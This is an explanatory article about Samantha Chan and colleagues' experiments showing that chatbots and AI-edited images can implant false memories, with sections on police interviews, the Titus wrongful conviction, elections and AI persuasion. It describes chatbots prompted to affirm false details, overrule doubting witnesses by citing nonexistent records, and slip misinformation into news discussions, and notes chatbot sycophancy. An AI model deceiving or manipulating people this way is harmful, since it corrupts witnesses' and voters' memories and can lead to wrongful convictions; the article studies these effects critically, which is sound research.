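# Samantha W. T. Chan on how AI can distort memory, persuade and manipulate

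## Who Samantha Chan is and what she and her co-authors argue

Samantha W. T. Chan is an Assistant Professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. She researches human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers around them, and much of her published work is about devices that help people remember. Since 2024 she has also co-written reports on three experiments in which artificial intelligence (AI) led people to remember things that never happened, and on a four-week trial of how regular chatbot use affects loneliness and dependence. Based on the three experiments, she and her co-authors argue that AI can change what people remember, and that anyone who relies on accurate memory, especially the police and the courts, should use it with care.

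In these papers, a false memory is a sincere recollection of something that did not happen or that happened very differently.

### From memory aids to false memories

Chan trained as an engineer. She received a bachelor's degree from the Singapore University of Technology and Design in 2016 and a doctorate in bioengineering from the University of Auckland in 2022, according to NTU Singapore's list of new computing and data science faculty, *New Faculty at CCDS (2025)*. She then joined the Fluid Interfaces group at the MIT Media Lab as a postdoctoral fellow, and the lab now lists her as a past member. According to her biography on the lab's website, *Samantha Chan*, her NTU post was to begin in January 2025.

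Her early papers deal with prospective memory, which is remembering to do something planned, such as taking a medicine. Chan, Zhang and Nanayakkara (2019), in *Prospero*, presented a wearable memory coach, reasoning that failures of prospective memory make up most everyday memory lapses and that training in memory strategies can reduce them. In the same year Chan, Buddhika and colleagues, in *ProspecFit*, evaluated digital prospective memory training for older adults. Her publication list, dblp's *Sam W. T. Chan*, shows that by 2020, some years before ChatGPT, she was working on a conversational agent for memory training. She and her colleagues used it to study how receptive people are to prompts at different levels of mental load.

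At MIT she helped build Memoro (2024), which puts a language model into an audio wearable. According to *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a later voice assistant for memory, Memoro's short spoken answers raised people's confidence in their recall without spoiling their conversations. Memoro can also work out from the conversation what the wearer needs to remember, without being asked. MemPal (2025) is a voice assistant that helps older adults find objects at home. Prototypes for Humanity, a showcase of research projects, says MemPal also gives safety reminders and summarises the person's activities for carers and doctors.

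The false-memory papers come from the same group as Memoro. Chan, Wazeer Zulfikar and Pattie Maes co-wrote both the Memoro preprint of March 2024 and the first false-memory preprint, which followed in August. The subjects are related because a device that supplies a forgotten fact can also supply a wrong one, and the wearer, having forgotten, has little to check it against. Memoro also made people more confident in what they recalled, which is welcome only if the recollection is true. Another of Chan's 2025 papers, on a system called ReLive, reports that walking through a virtual-reality scene built from one's own old videos can add detail and feeling to a memory, but if someone has edited the video, some of the added detail will be false.

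NTU's summary of Chan's research lists wearable sensing, brain-computer interfaces and extended reality, but not false memory, which is one of several topics she works on.

### The four studies and Chan's place in them

Chan is listed first on one of the four papers, the witness study. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery and tested whether misleading questions from a chatbot distorted their memory of it more than the same questions on a form. Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and Aditya Suri are equal first authors. They designed the experiment, then ran it and analysed the results with Zulfikar. Maes and the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus supervised.

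She is a later author on the other three. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a set of photographs, then showed them the set again either unchanged, edited with AI or turned into short AI videos, and asked what the originals had contained. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article and tested whether a misleading chatbot distorted their memory of it more than a misleading summary did. Chan is third of five authors on both. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT daily for four weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence rather than memory. Chan is fifth of eleven authors, four of whom worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

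### The psychology behind the argument

The oldest part of the argument goes back to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who held that people rebuild an event when they remember it, rather than replaying a recording, and that their expectations and beliefs affect the result. Loftus, now at the University of California, Irvine, has spent some fifty years showing how easily other people can interfere with this process. In her best-known early experiment, with John Palmer, participants watched a car accident on film and then estimated the speed of the cars. Their estimates varied with the verb used in the question, such as "hit" or "contacted".

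Someone who is unsure of a speed may simply take a hint from the wording, so a changed estimate is not quite a changed memory. Misleading questions, which take a false detail for granted while asking about something else, affect memory more directly. In the witness study, the interviewer asks about a security camera outside the shop where the robbers left their car, but the robbers came on foot. A person trying to recall the camera may not question the car, and may later report having seen it. Psychologists call it the misinformation effect when misleading information received after an event changes someone's memory of it. Loftus told The Atlantic (*Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, 2024) that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is among the most powerful ways to manipulate memory, whether a human or an AI does it.

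The usual explanation for why people fail to notice is a source monitoring error, in which they remember a detail but mistake where it came from. BBC Science Focus' *AI has probably already faked one of your memories* likens the record of a memory's origin to a tag, which can fade while the rest of the memory stays. Most people have had this experience when they recognise an actor in a film but can't say from where. Without the tag, a detail an interviewer mentioned can feel much the same as one the witness saw.

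Other experiments tried to implant memories of whole events. In the "Lost in the Mall" study, researchers suggested to participants that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children, and 25% came to report a memory of it. A recent, larger replication by Murphy and colleagues found 35%. Chan and colleagues cite both figures, along with a pooled analysis by Scoboria and colleagues of eight implantation studies with 423 participants. Because the studies had counted false memories in different ways, Scoboria's group scored all the cases by one standard. They found false memories in 30.4% of cases and partial acceptance of the event in another 23%. The false memory rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included details about the person's own life and an exercise in imagining the event, but no photograph of it.

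That last condition doesn't fit the assumption that pictures always make suggestion stronger. But in the paper on edited images, Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an experiment in which half the participants formed complete or partial false memories after seeing a fake childhood photograph and doing guided imagery over three interviews.

None of these percentages can be fairly compared with the results of the AI experiments. They are the shares of people who came to accept an entire invented episode from childhood, whereas the AI experiments altered people's memories of details in something they had just watched, looked at or read. Altering details is easier and, outside a courtroom, often matters less.

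### The argument in steps

The first step, that suggestion can alter memory, comes into the AI papers largely unchanged from the psychology just described. Loftus co-authored all three papers, and the survey in the witness study follows a method she published in 1975.

The new step is the second one, that AI can do the suggesting, though it had some precedent before 2024. The witness paper mentions an earlier experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a memory test. The robot influenced them about as much as a human did, and 77% of the false words turned up in their answers. Axios' *Deepfakes and false memories* (2019) reported researchers' worries about doctored pictures. Chan and her co-authors add chatbots that write their own replies and the kind of AI editing that now comes with an ordinary phone.

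Earlier research on witness interviews found that confirmatory feedback, which tells people their answer is right whether or not it is, strengthens false memories and makes people surer of them. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with the user instead of saying what is true, so Chan and her co-authors have reason to expect them to give such feedback routinely. In the witness study, however, the chatbot agreed because the researchers had instructed it to.

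As part of the second step, Pataranutaporn and colleagues also argue in the edited-images paper that AI can automate the labour that once limited how many people anyone could mislead. In older studies, researchers edited the pictures by hand, planned the interviews and had to win each participant's trust. They cite Google's "Best Take", which combines the best parts of several shots, and the editing tools in Apple's and Samsung's phones. Their claim about scale is a reasonable inference from what these tools can do, not an experimental result. An experiment with 200 people can show that an edited picture distorts memory, but not how many edited pictures people see in daily life or how often they mistake one for the original.

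Third, as Pataranutaporn says in F. D. Flam's Bloomberg column *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* (2025), "People don't usually question their own memory." He contrasts this with deepfakes, which require a forger to build something convincing, such as a copy of a newspaper's website. To plant a false memory, it is enough to persuade people that they once read something there. In the same column, Loftus blames the common belief that memory works like a tape recorder. People who believe this understand that they forget things, but they do not expect their memories to gain false details.

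The edited-images paper also says that false memories resist correction and leave people more open to further falsehoods. This claim again draws on older psychology research. In the witness study, Chan and her colleagues measured how sure people were of their memories and tested them again a week later, which is evidence that the memories last, but they never told participants the truth to see whether the false memories would persist. There is also no outside test that can show whether a memory is true. Chan and her colleagues review the brain-imaging research and conclude that true and false memories look too similar on a scan, and that scanning is too expensive and cumbersome for practical use.

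Chan and her co-authors conclude that AI needs safeguards wherever accurate memory matters, and the witness paper names legal proceedings, clinical settings and education. That conclusion holds only if AI distorts memory more than whatever it would replace. Human interviewers also ask leading questions, whose effects on memory Loftus spent her career studying, so a badly run police interview is hardly a safe alternative to a chatbot. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on what each experiment compared the AI with.

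Chan and her co-authors do not object to all technology that works on memory, and Chan builds some herself. In both the witness paper and the edited-images paper, they suggest that the same techniques might one day soften the memories of people with post-traumatic stress disorder, under strict ethical control.

### Who speaks for the research

Press coverage of the argument has mostly featured Chan's co-authors. In August 2024, The Atlantic quoted Pataranutaporn and Loftus. Pataranutaporn said that a model's hallucinations (the false statements it generates) do not stop with the model and "can make us hallucinate as well", a remark the MIT Media Lab reproduces on its website. Loftus said that positive feedback makes people more likely to accept a claim, "true or false". Flam's column a year later quoted the same two. Maes has discussed the group's work on AI and cognition with The Washington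 Post, according to the MIT Media Lab.

Some coverage misattributes the studies. Flam calls Pataranutaporn the lead author of all three memory experiments. He led two of them, but he shares lead authorship of the witness study with Chan and Suri, and Chan is listed first. The photography site The Phoblographer, in *Are AI-Edited Photos Killing Our Beloved Memories* (2025), attributes the edited-images study to Chan "and her team", although Pataranutaporn was its lead author.

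Some explanations of the research are also wrong. MIT News quotes Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, who thought the chatbot in the witness study drew its power from tailoring each question to the person's previous answers. The questions were fixed, and they were the same for the form and both chatbots. The language model wrote only the replies to people's answers, so the result is about feedback and has little to do with clever questioning.

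Chan spoke to New Scientist about the edited-images study in September 2024. According to MIT News, she was most worried about cases "when the user isn't aware of it", and she wanted companies to help users keep or recognise the unaltered picture. Her comments in that interview concern photographs and videos. The source for her position on AI in police interviews is the witness paper, which she wrote with five co-authors.

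## AI interviewers, police work and the courts

In the witness study, Chan and her colleagues had a chatbot posing as a police interviewer ask the kind of misleading question that Loftus had asked people on paper in the 1970s. The group bases its warning about AI in police work mainly on this experiment.

### The robbery experiment

Chan and colleagues recruited 200 adults online and told them the study was about how people view video coverage of a crime. Each person watched two and a half minutes of silent security-camera footage of a real armed robbery in a shop, which they could not pause. They then played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes to put some time between the video and the questions. The researchers then assigned them at random to four groups of 50.

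The control group got no questions at this stage. A second group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. The other two groups answered the same questions in a chat window, talking to what the researchers introduced as an AI police chatbot. One group's chatbot followed a fixed script, asking each question and moving on after the answer. The other group's chatbot was generative and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to comment on people's answers as well.

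The five false details were the robbers' car, a knife, a backpack for the cash, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. After a second break, everyone took a memory test that included a question on each detail, such as whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and the researchers counted any answer above 4 on those five questions as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 took the same test again.

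Chan and colleagues print two of the exchanges. The first begins with the question about the security camera and the robbers' car. The participant typed "yes", answering about the camera. The chatbot replied that this was correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, and it praised the participant's attention to detail. By the end of the exchange, the participant had read about the car three times without mentioning it.

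In the second exchange, the chatbot asked whether a customer got down on the ground when threatened by "the robber with the tattoo". No robber had a tattoo, and the participant was not sure that any did. The chatbot answered that this did not match "the records we have", that a tattoo might have been hard to notice, and that only a small percentage of people had observed it. On the memory test, the participant reported seeing a tattoo.

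### What the percentages count

| Group | False memories out of five, same day | Share of answers | False memories out of five, a week later | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no questions) | 0.54 | 10.8% | 1.02 | 20.4% |
| Form | 1.08 | 21.6% | 1.46 | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 26.8% | 1.42 | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 36.4% | 1.84 | 36.8% |

On the day of the experiment, people who had talked to the generative chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as those who had filled in the form. The percentages are shares of answers, calculated by dividing the average number of false memories by five, so 1.82 becomes 36.4%. Chan and colleagues describe the figure that way in their abstract, but elsewhere write that 36.4% of users were misled. Flam wrote in her column that about a third of the participants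 who got misleading questions recalled the robbers arriving by car, although the figure is an average over all five details.

The share of people who accepted at least one false detail was larger. Given the generative-chatbot group's average of 1.82 false details out of five and the reported standard deviation of 1.24, at least two thirds of the group must have reported one or more. If about a third had accepted all five and everyone else none, the average could have been the same, but the scores would have been much more spread out. By the same calculation, at least a quarter of the control group, who were asked no misleading questions, also reported at least one false detail, so some of these errors are ordinary mistakes or guesses. Compared with the control group, the form added about 11 percentage points and the generative chatbot about 26.

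A week later, the generative-chatbot group's false memories had hardly changed, but the control group's had nearly doubled and the form group's had also risen. The chatbot group still had more false memories than the control group, but the gap had shrunk from 25.6 points to 16.4. Its gap with the form group had shrunk from 14.8 points to 7.6 and was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it. The false memories lasted, but the experiment does not establish that a chatbot leaves a witness worse off than a misleading form does a week after the interview.

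Chan and colleagues suggest that the false memories from the chatbots were more stable, and that source monitoring errors explain the rise in the other groups. The control group probably picked up false details from the memory test itself. Participants had to answer whether they had seen a car, a knife or a tattoo, so they had encountered every false detail a week before they took the test again.

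### Why the generative chatbot had more effect

Chan and colleagues suggest several reasons why the generative chatbot may have led people to form false memories. A conversation is more engaging than a form, so people may take in more of what it suggests. The chatbot also gave confirmatory feedback, and people may see an AI system as an authority. They suggest that the chatbot's sycophancy may also explain why people were confident in their false memories.

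The scripted chatbot held a conversation of sorts and carried the same police label as the generative one, yet its result did not differ significantly from the form's. Groups of 50 are too small to rule out a modest effect, but if conversation or the police label had caused most of the generative chatbot's effect, the scripted chatbot's result should have been closer to it. The main difference between the two chatbots was that only the generative one gave feedback on people's answers.

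However, the chatbot's feedback combined telling people they were right with repeating the false detail, adding to it and sometimes praising them. Repetition alone can strengthen a false memory, according to earlier research that Chan and colleagues cite. The experiment had no group that got confirmation without repetition, and none that got the same feedback from a script. A form that printed "Correct" and a sentence about the robbers' car might have worked as well, so it's unclear whether the language model was needed.

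Sycophancy fits the experiment less well than it first appears to. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to treat the false details as facts. It was to use phrases such as "in line with the evidence" when someone went along with a false detail, and "not consistent with what most people said" when someone's answer contradicted the supposed facts. A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with the participant who doubted the tattoo, but this one overruled them by appealing to police records. A police officer might do the same if the file were wrong and the officer trusted it over the witness. This realistic danger comes from whoever briefs the interviewer rather than from sycophancy.

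The case for feedback also depends on which statistical correction is used. Researchers who make several comparisons usually apply a correction because one comparison may look significant by luck. Chan and colleagues name the strict Bonferroni correction in their methods section but use the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction in their results. Under Bonferroni, the difference between the two chatbots would not be significant, and the difference between the generative chatbot and the form would be borderline. The milder correction is defensible because the researchers had registered both predictions in advance, but the comparison that isolates feedback still needs repeating with more people.

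They had also predicted that age, gender and education would affect how susceptible people were to false memories, but none of the three did. People who had used chatbots less formed more false memories, as did people with more experience of AI in general and those more interested in crime investigations. Chan and colleagues count this as support for their prediction, which is a generous reading, and the first two results are hard to reconcile. They suggest that people can know about AI in general without knowing how chatbots go wrong.

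The experiment had no human interviewer, so police can't use it to judge whether a chatbot is more dangerous than an officer who asks the same questions.

### How sure people were

Chan and colleagues report that people who had talked to the generative chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. They measured confidence by how far each false answer was above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so a 5 scored 1, a 6 scored 2 and a 7 scored 3. Every false memory therefore scores at least 1, yet the averages were 0.48 for the control group, 0.84 for the form, 0.81 for the scripted chatbot and 1.02 for the generative chatbot.

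Averages below 1 are possible only if the calculation included zeros, which probably came from people who had no false memories. If so, the average rises when more people have a false memory, even if nobody is any surer. For example, if everyone with a false memory scored 1.5, a group in which a third of people had one would average 0.5, and a group in which two thirds had one would average 1.0. The second group would look twice as confident, although the people with false memories were equally sure in both. The finding about confidence may therefore partly reflect how many people had false memories.

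This is an inference from the published tables. Their standard errors also imply that the averages cover about 44 to 48 people per group instead of 50, which the researchers do not explain. They have posted their raw data online, so anyone could settle the question by recalculating the averages for only people who had a false memory.

Even taken at face value, the scores do not show that feedback made people surer of their false memories on the first day, because the three groups that got misleading questions did not differ significantly. After a week, the generative-chatbot group was significantly more confident than the scripted-chatbot group, but not significantly more confident than the form group. People seem to have been more confident in true memories than in false ones throughout. On the same scale, their confidence in true memories averaged between 2.1 and 2.3 in every group on the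 first day.

### The Titus case

Confidence matters in court because jurors judge a witness's memory partly by how sure the witness sounds. Pataranutaporn and colleagues make the legal argument most fully in their paper on edited images. They worry that witnesses and jurors may see doctored pictures and invented posts that circulate after a crime, absorb a false detail and later recall it as their own knowledge. A witness who began with a vague memory could then testify with false certainty. The researchers cite the wrongful conviction of Steve Titus as a warning.

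In October 1980 a man raped a 17-year-old hitchhiker near the Seattle-Tacoma airport. Police arrested Titus, whose car had a temporary licence tag in the rear window like the one she remembered. When they showed her a set of photographs, she said Titus looked "the closest" to her attacker, according to *The fiction of memory*, TED Blog's summary of a 2013 talk by Loftus, who worked on the case. By the trial she was certain he was the man. A jury convicted Titus in March 1981 (Pataranutaporn and colleagues give the year as 1980).

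The conviction lasted three months. Henderson (1981), in *Looking back at Titus case*, reported that a court overturned it in June on evidence from a Seattle Times investigation, and that the victim had since identified another man from a photograph. That man later pleaded guilty, according to Forejustice's *Wrongly Convicted Database Record*. Titus had lost his job and run up nearly $10,000 in legal debts. He died of a heart attack in 1985, aged 35, three weeks before his lawsuit against the Port of Seattle was due to begin.

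The case shows how an innocent man can be harmed when a victim's identification changes from "closest" to certain. It is weaker support for a warning about AI in particular, because people using ordinary police methods put the pressure on her memory. She also misidentified a face, whereas the witness study tested memory for objects and clothing.

The verdict did not depend on the victim's memory alone. Henderson (1981), in *Recap*, listed other evidence that changed before or during the trial. The victim had told police that the rapist picked her up at 6:45 p.m., but in court she said 6:30. The earlier time helped the prosecution, because a phone bill showed a call from Titus's home at 7. Police had photographed tyre tracks that they attributed to the rapist's car, but when the tracks did not match Titus's tyres, a detective testified that they were the wrong tracks. Titus accused the police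 of manufacturing evidence. The police chief and the prosecutor's office reviewed the case after the conviction and found no fault, but Forejustice lists official misconduct and eyewitness error as causes of the conviction.

A chatbot might even have helped in one respect. Titus gave the police a statement on the day of his arrest, but nobody put it into a written report until four months later, two days before the trial, and he disputed the times in it. A chatbot produces a transcript during the interview, which a defence lawyer could search for leading questions. That would help a court decide how much weight to give a witness, but it would not restore the witness's original memory.

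### What police use AI for

Recent American news reports mostly describe police using AI in different ways from the one Chan and her colleagues simulated. According to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026), a small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI to help officers write reports, and the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) describes an email to police agencies about disclosing AI use in written accounts. MCAO is the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which prosecutes crimes in and around Phoenix, Arizona. *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (Here & Now, 2026) covers a company that sells AI-run online personas to police departments.

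Report-writing tools could also affect officers' memories. An officer may reread a report months later, before testifying, and any mistake the software introduced would then act as misleading information received after the event. The witness study did not test this, but the same psychology would apply.

Some systems come closer to interviewing. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, cite early deployments in which conversational agents handle parts of an investigation or make it easier for the public to report a crime. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, recommends asking witnesses a short set of standard questions at or near the scene, before any full interview. When no officer is free to ask them, the witness usually goes without, and researchers have started to try out chatbots for these cases.

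### Chatbots that ask neutral questions

Dando and Adam, in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025), built a chatbot to ask those first questions and compared it with a human interviewer, a comparison Chan and colleagues had not made. Ninety adults watched a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, the chatbot questioned a third of them, a person questioned another third, and the rest were not questioned. The questions followed the College of Policing's guidance and did not suggest anything false. A week later, the same interviewer questioned everyone in depth and face to face.

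People who had used the chatbot then recalled an average of 57 correct details out of 111. Those who had spoken to a person recalled 52, not a significant difference, and those who had given no early account recalled 38. About 89% of what the chatbot group said was accurate, compared with 90% after a human interview and 85% after no early interview. Recalling an event soon afterwards seems to help people remember it, whether a person or a program prompts them.

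Dando and Adam also write that both kinds of early interview reduced confabulations, meaning reports of things that were not in the film, but their own table casts doubt on this. It lists averages of 0.9 for the chatbot group, 1.6 for the human-interview group and 0.7 for people with no early interview. On those figures, the chatbot made little difference and the human interview increased confabulations. The numbers are small in every group, and the gain in correct details does not depend on them.

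They also found that people's confidence did not predict their accuracy, on the same day or a week later. This is a reason not to trust witnesses just because they are confident, whoever questioned them, and it applies to Titus's case as much as to chatbot interviews.

ChatCharlie asks set questions and stores the answers, so it resembles Chan's scripted chatbot without the misleading questions. The two experiments are compatible, since a chatbot can protect a memory by asking neutral questions and damage it by asserting falsehoods. The researchers fixed the questions in both, so neither experiment measures how often a language model that writes its own questions would introduce a false detail unprompted.

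Researchers have given language models more freedom in work with children. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* compared models with human interviewers in interviews with children who had witnessed a staged event. In the first experiment, either a model or a person came up with the opening questions meant to put the child at ease, and every child was then asked the same questions about the event. Children talked more and gave more detail with the model, and later recalled the event more accurately, though they liked both kinds of interviewer equally. The second experiment standardised the opening and let the model or person come up with the questions about the event. According to HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), the two experiments cover both rapport and the way interviewers phrase their questions. The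 first result is encouraging for using AI to get a nervous witness talking, but because the questions about the event were standardised, the experiment didn't test the model in the part of an interview where a leading question does the most harm.

Witnesses may also use AI on their own. Zhou and colleagues showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery and, after a 15-minute wait, had them write a witness statement with help from GPT. The study compared ordinary GPT with a version that followed a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. With the guided version, people who felt they remembered clearly tended to be the ones who did. With ordinary GPT, people who felt they had understood the event well were more inclined to trust what it wrote, and the group as a whole judged the intruder more harshly. The study is small, and without a group that wrote unaided it cannot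 show whether GPT made anyone's memory worse. But some users of ordinary GPT asked it to supply details they might have missed, even though it had not been shown the video.

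## Misleading chatbots, edited pictures and elections

The other two memory studies Chan co-wrote tested whether AI can distort what people remember of an article or a photograph. Far more people read the news and see pictures of public events than ever give a witness statement. Chan and her co-authors cite the photograph study to argue that AI could affect elections.

### A chatbot that discusses the news

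In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave 180 people one of three articles to read, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. As Hedrih (2026) explains in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, participants then did a short unrelated task, and the researchers split them at random into five groups of 36. The control group did nothing further. Two groups read a summary written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, one group getting an accurate version and the other a version that included false points. The last two groups discussed the article with GPT-4o, which was honest with one group and misleading with the other.

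Everyone then answered yes, no or unsure to 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article, and rated their confidence in each answer. Ten of the points were real and five were false.

People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest real points. A blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, puts their rate of false memories at 2.92 times the control group's. That ratio doesn't show how many false memories they had, and it can look large if the control group had very few.

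Hedrih reports that people who read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control and honest groups, but that the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' abstract is compatible with this. They write that the misleading summary "increased false memory occurrence", but use the word "significantly" only for the chatbot. The experiment did not establish that the summary caused the increase, but it doesn't rule that out either, because groups of 36 could easily miss a modest effect.

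Flam therefore goes too far in writing that dishonest summaries or chatbots can "easily insert" false memories. A one-line news item on the MIT Media Lab's website also says that AI summaries implant false memories. It credits studies from the lab and Georgetown University but gives no figures.

The blog post reproduces part of a conversation about the shoplifting article. The chatbot mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the person thought about balancing security and privacy. The person answered the question without challenging the claim, as with the misleading questions in the robbery experiment.

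Someone who later said that the article had mentioned this pretext would be making a source monitoring error, because they had read the claim in the chat. Making this error is different from believing the claim. A person could wrongly remember the article reporting it and still think it was nonsense, or could believe it and remember correctly that it came from the chatbot.

It's also unclear which part of the conversation distorted people's memories. As in the witness study, repetition may have contributed. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the misinformation effect, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to accept a falsehood about a burglary if the questioner had mentioned it three times instead of once.

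In the witness study, Chan and her colleagues reported greater confidence in false memories, but here people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less sure of their true memories than people in the honest groups were. A voter in that position might start to doubt what they correctly remembered reading, even without being convinced of anything false.

Hedrih points out that the researchers tested memory straight away, using articles that were the participants' only source and had no particular personal importance to them. People following an election hear from competing sources, trust some more than others, and can look things up.

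### Edited photographs and videos

In the edited-images experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people 24 photographs of everyday scenes, news events and documentary subjects. Participants had two minutes to flip through them, or about five seconds per picture. After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, they saw a second set of images, labelled as AI-enhanced.

The researchers had used Adobe Photoshop's AI tools to edit 12 of the 24 pictures. In a wedding photograph, they made an unsmiling bride smile. In other pictures they added a military vehicle, changed the time of day or changed a runner's ethnicity. One group of 50 saw the edited set, and a second group saw five-second videos that a different AI tool had made from that set. A third group saw videos of the original pictures, and the control group saw the originals again.

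Everyone then answered a question about each original picture, such as whether the bride had been smiling, with the relevant part covered. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a false memory, and the table gives the results for the 12 pictures they had edited.

| What people saw second | False memories out of 12 | Share of answers | Confidence in false memories (1 to 7) |
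|---|---|---|---|
| Original images (control) | 2.27 | 18.9% | 4.54 |
| Videos of original images | 2.84 | 23.7% | 4.38 |
| Edited images | 3.77 | 31.4% | 5.03 |
| Videos of edited images | 4.64 | 38.7% | 5.41 |

People who saw the edited pictures got about one and a half more pictures wrong out of 12 than the control group did, and people who saw them as videos got nearly two and a half more wrong. Both differences were statistically significant. The groups did equally well on the 12 unedited pictures, which suggests that the edits caused the extra errors.

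Turning pictures into videos affected people's memories less than editing the pictures did. Videos of the original pictures did not produce significantly more false memories than the pictures themselves, although Flam writes that people exposed to "any level of AI manipulation" had significantly more. Videos of edited pictures did not produce significantly more false memories than edited stills either, but they did reduce the number of correct answers from 6.5 out of 12 to 5.3.

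Pataranutaporn and colleagues stress that people were confident in their false memories, but confidence was significantly higher than in the control group only for videos of edited pictures, where it was 1.19 times as high. As in the witness study, some of that gap may come from scoring people with no false memories as zero, since confidence scores varied almost twice as much in the control group as in the edited-images group.

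Two findings matter for politics. The pattern held for news pictures as well as everyday ones, and people who distrusted official information were not significantly less susceptible. Younger people had slightly more false memories, about 0.3 of a picture more for every ten years younger they were. Loftus and colleagues note in their review that older adults usually accept misinformation more readily than young adults do, so the age result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

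### From a false memory to a vote

In the edited-images paper, Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe how false memories could influence an election, using the arguments over crowd sizes in the 2024 American presidential campaign as their example. Someone goes to a rally and later sees a picture of it on social media in which AI has subtly changed the size or mood of the crowd. Their memory shifts to match the picture, and they overestimate the candidate's popularity. They then move towards what they think is the majority view, which might affect how they vote and, if enough people do the same, who wins.

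The experiment measured only the change in memory. The researchers did not ask participants how popular a politician was, what they thought of a policy or how they would vote. All the participants lived in the United States. To keep American politics out of the experiment, the researchers used pictures of politicians from countries with little influence on it.

A rally is also easier to remember than a photograph seen for five seconds, so a single edited picture might distort a rally-goer's memory less than it distorted memories in the experiment. But the rally-goer might see the picture weeks later, or many times. Loftus and colleagues report that people accept misinformation more readily after a long gap, when the original memory has weakened.

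Even if the memory does change, that may not affect how the person votes. Most people at a rally already support the candidate, and Loftus and colleagues cite evidence that people more readily form false memories that fit what they already believe. So the people most likely to remember a candidate's crowd as bigger than it was may be those who already planned to vote for that candidate. A voter who opposes the candidate and overestimates the crowd might be impressed, or might be alarmed enough to make sure to vote.

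An edited picture of a rally crowd can also mislead people who were not there, even if it gives them no false memory. The memory experiment suggests that seeing the real event does not fully protect people from being misled. Those who saw it are a small part of the electorate, but others may trust them as witnesses.

The same paper gives a stronger example, in which someone adds soldiers or violence to footage of a peaceful protest. People who saw the original footage or attended the protest might then remember it as violent. This is closer to what the researchers tested, since one of their edits added a military vehicle. The link to political opinion is also more direct, because people's views of protesters depend on whether the protest was violent, whereas the size of a crowd is little reason to vote for a candidate.

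Loftus raised a different worry with Flam, about push polls. In these, a supposed pollster puts a falsehood into a question, such as what you would think of Joe Biden if you knew he had been convicted of tax evasion. She found it chilling to consider how effectively AI might do this at scale. A push poll resembles the misleading questions in the witness study, but people in that study had just watched the robbery. Few voters have any memory of a politician's tax affairs to distort, so a push poll would more likely give them a new false belief.

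The political fakes researchers find in circulation are often cruder than the edits in the experiment. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 cases and found that 58 misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or said. Most of these used AI-generated video or audio to impersonate a politician, for example to announce a policy that did not exist. Viewers who believe such a fake are deceived about something new, rather than losing an accurate memory as a rally-goer does when trusting an altered picture.

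### Memory, belief and opinion

Researchers can check a memory of a crowd against a photograph and count a false memory as an error. They can't check an opinion about whether a tax is fair in this way, so they can only measure how far it moved. Memories and opinions can also change independently. A person can misremember the bride's smile without changing any opinion, and a good argument can change a voter's mind without altering their memory.

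Believing that an event happened is also different from remembering it. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment by Shaw and Porter in which 70% of participants appeared to remember committing a crime as teenagers that they had not committed. When other researchers rescored the accounts by different criteria, they classed 26% as false memories and 43% as false beliefs, in which people accepted that the event had happened but did not remember it. If belief and memory can differ for something as personal as committing a crime, a false memory of a rally is weak evidence that someone's view of a candidate has changed.

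Opinions may also be harder to change. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* refers to an argument, going back to Francis Bacon, that people often revise their understanding of the facts when they see new evidence but are slow to change existing opinions. On that view, AI could alter many people's memories of an event but change few of their votes.

Memory is still worth studying separately. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A false memory belongs with manipulation. Someone who seems to remember a violent protest has no obvious reason to ask whether it took place. An experiment that measures only how well arguments work would not detect false memories.

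### What the persuasion experiments found

Other researchers have measured how far AI can move opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rate it again. AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as canvassers did.

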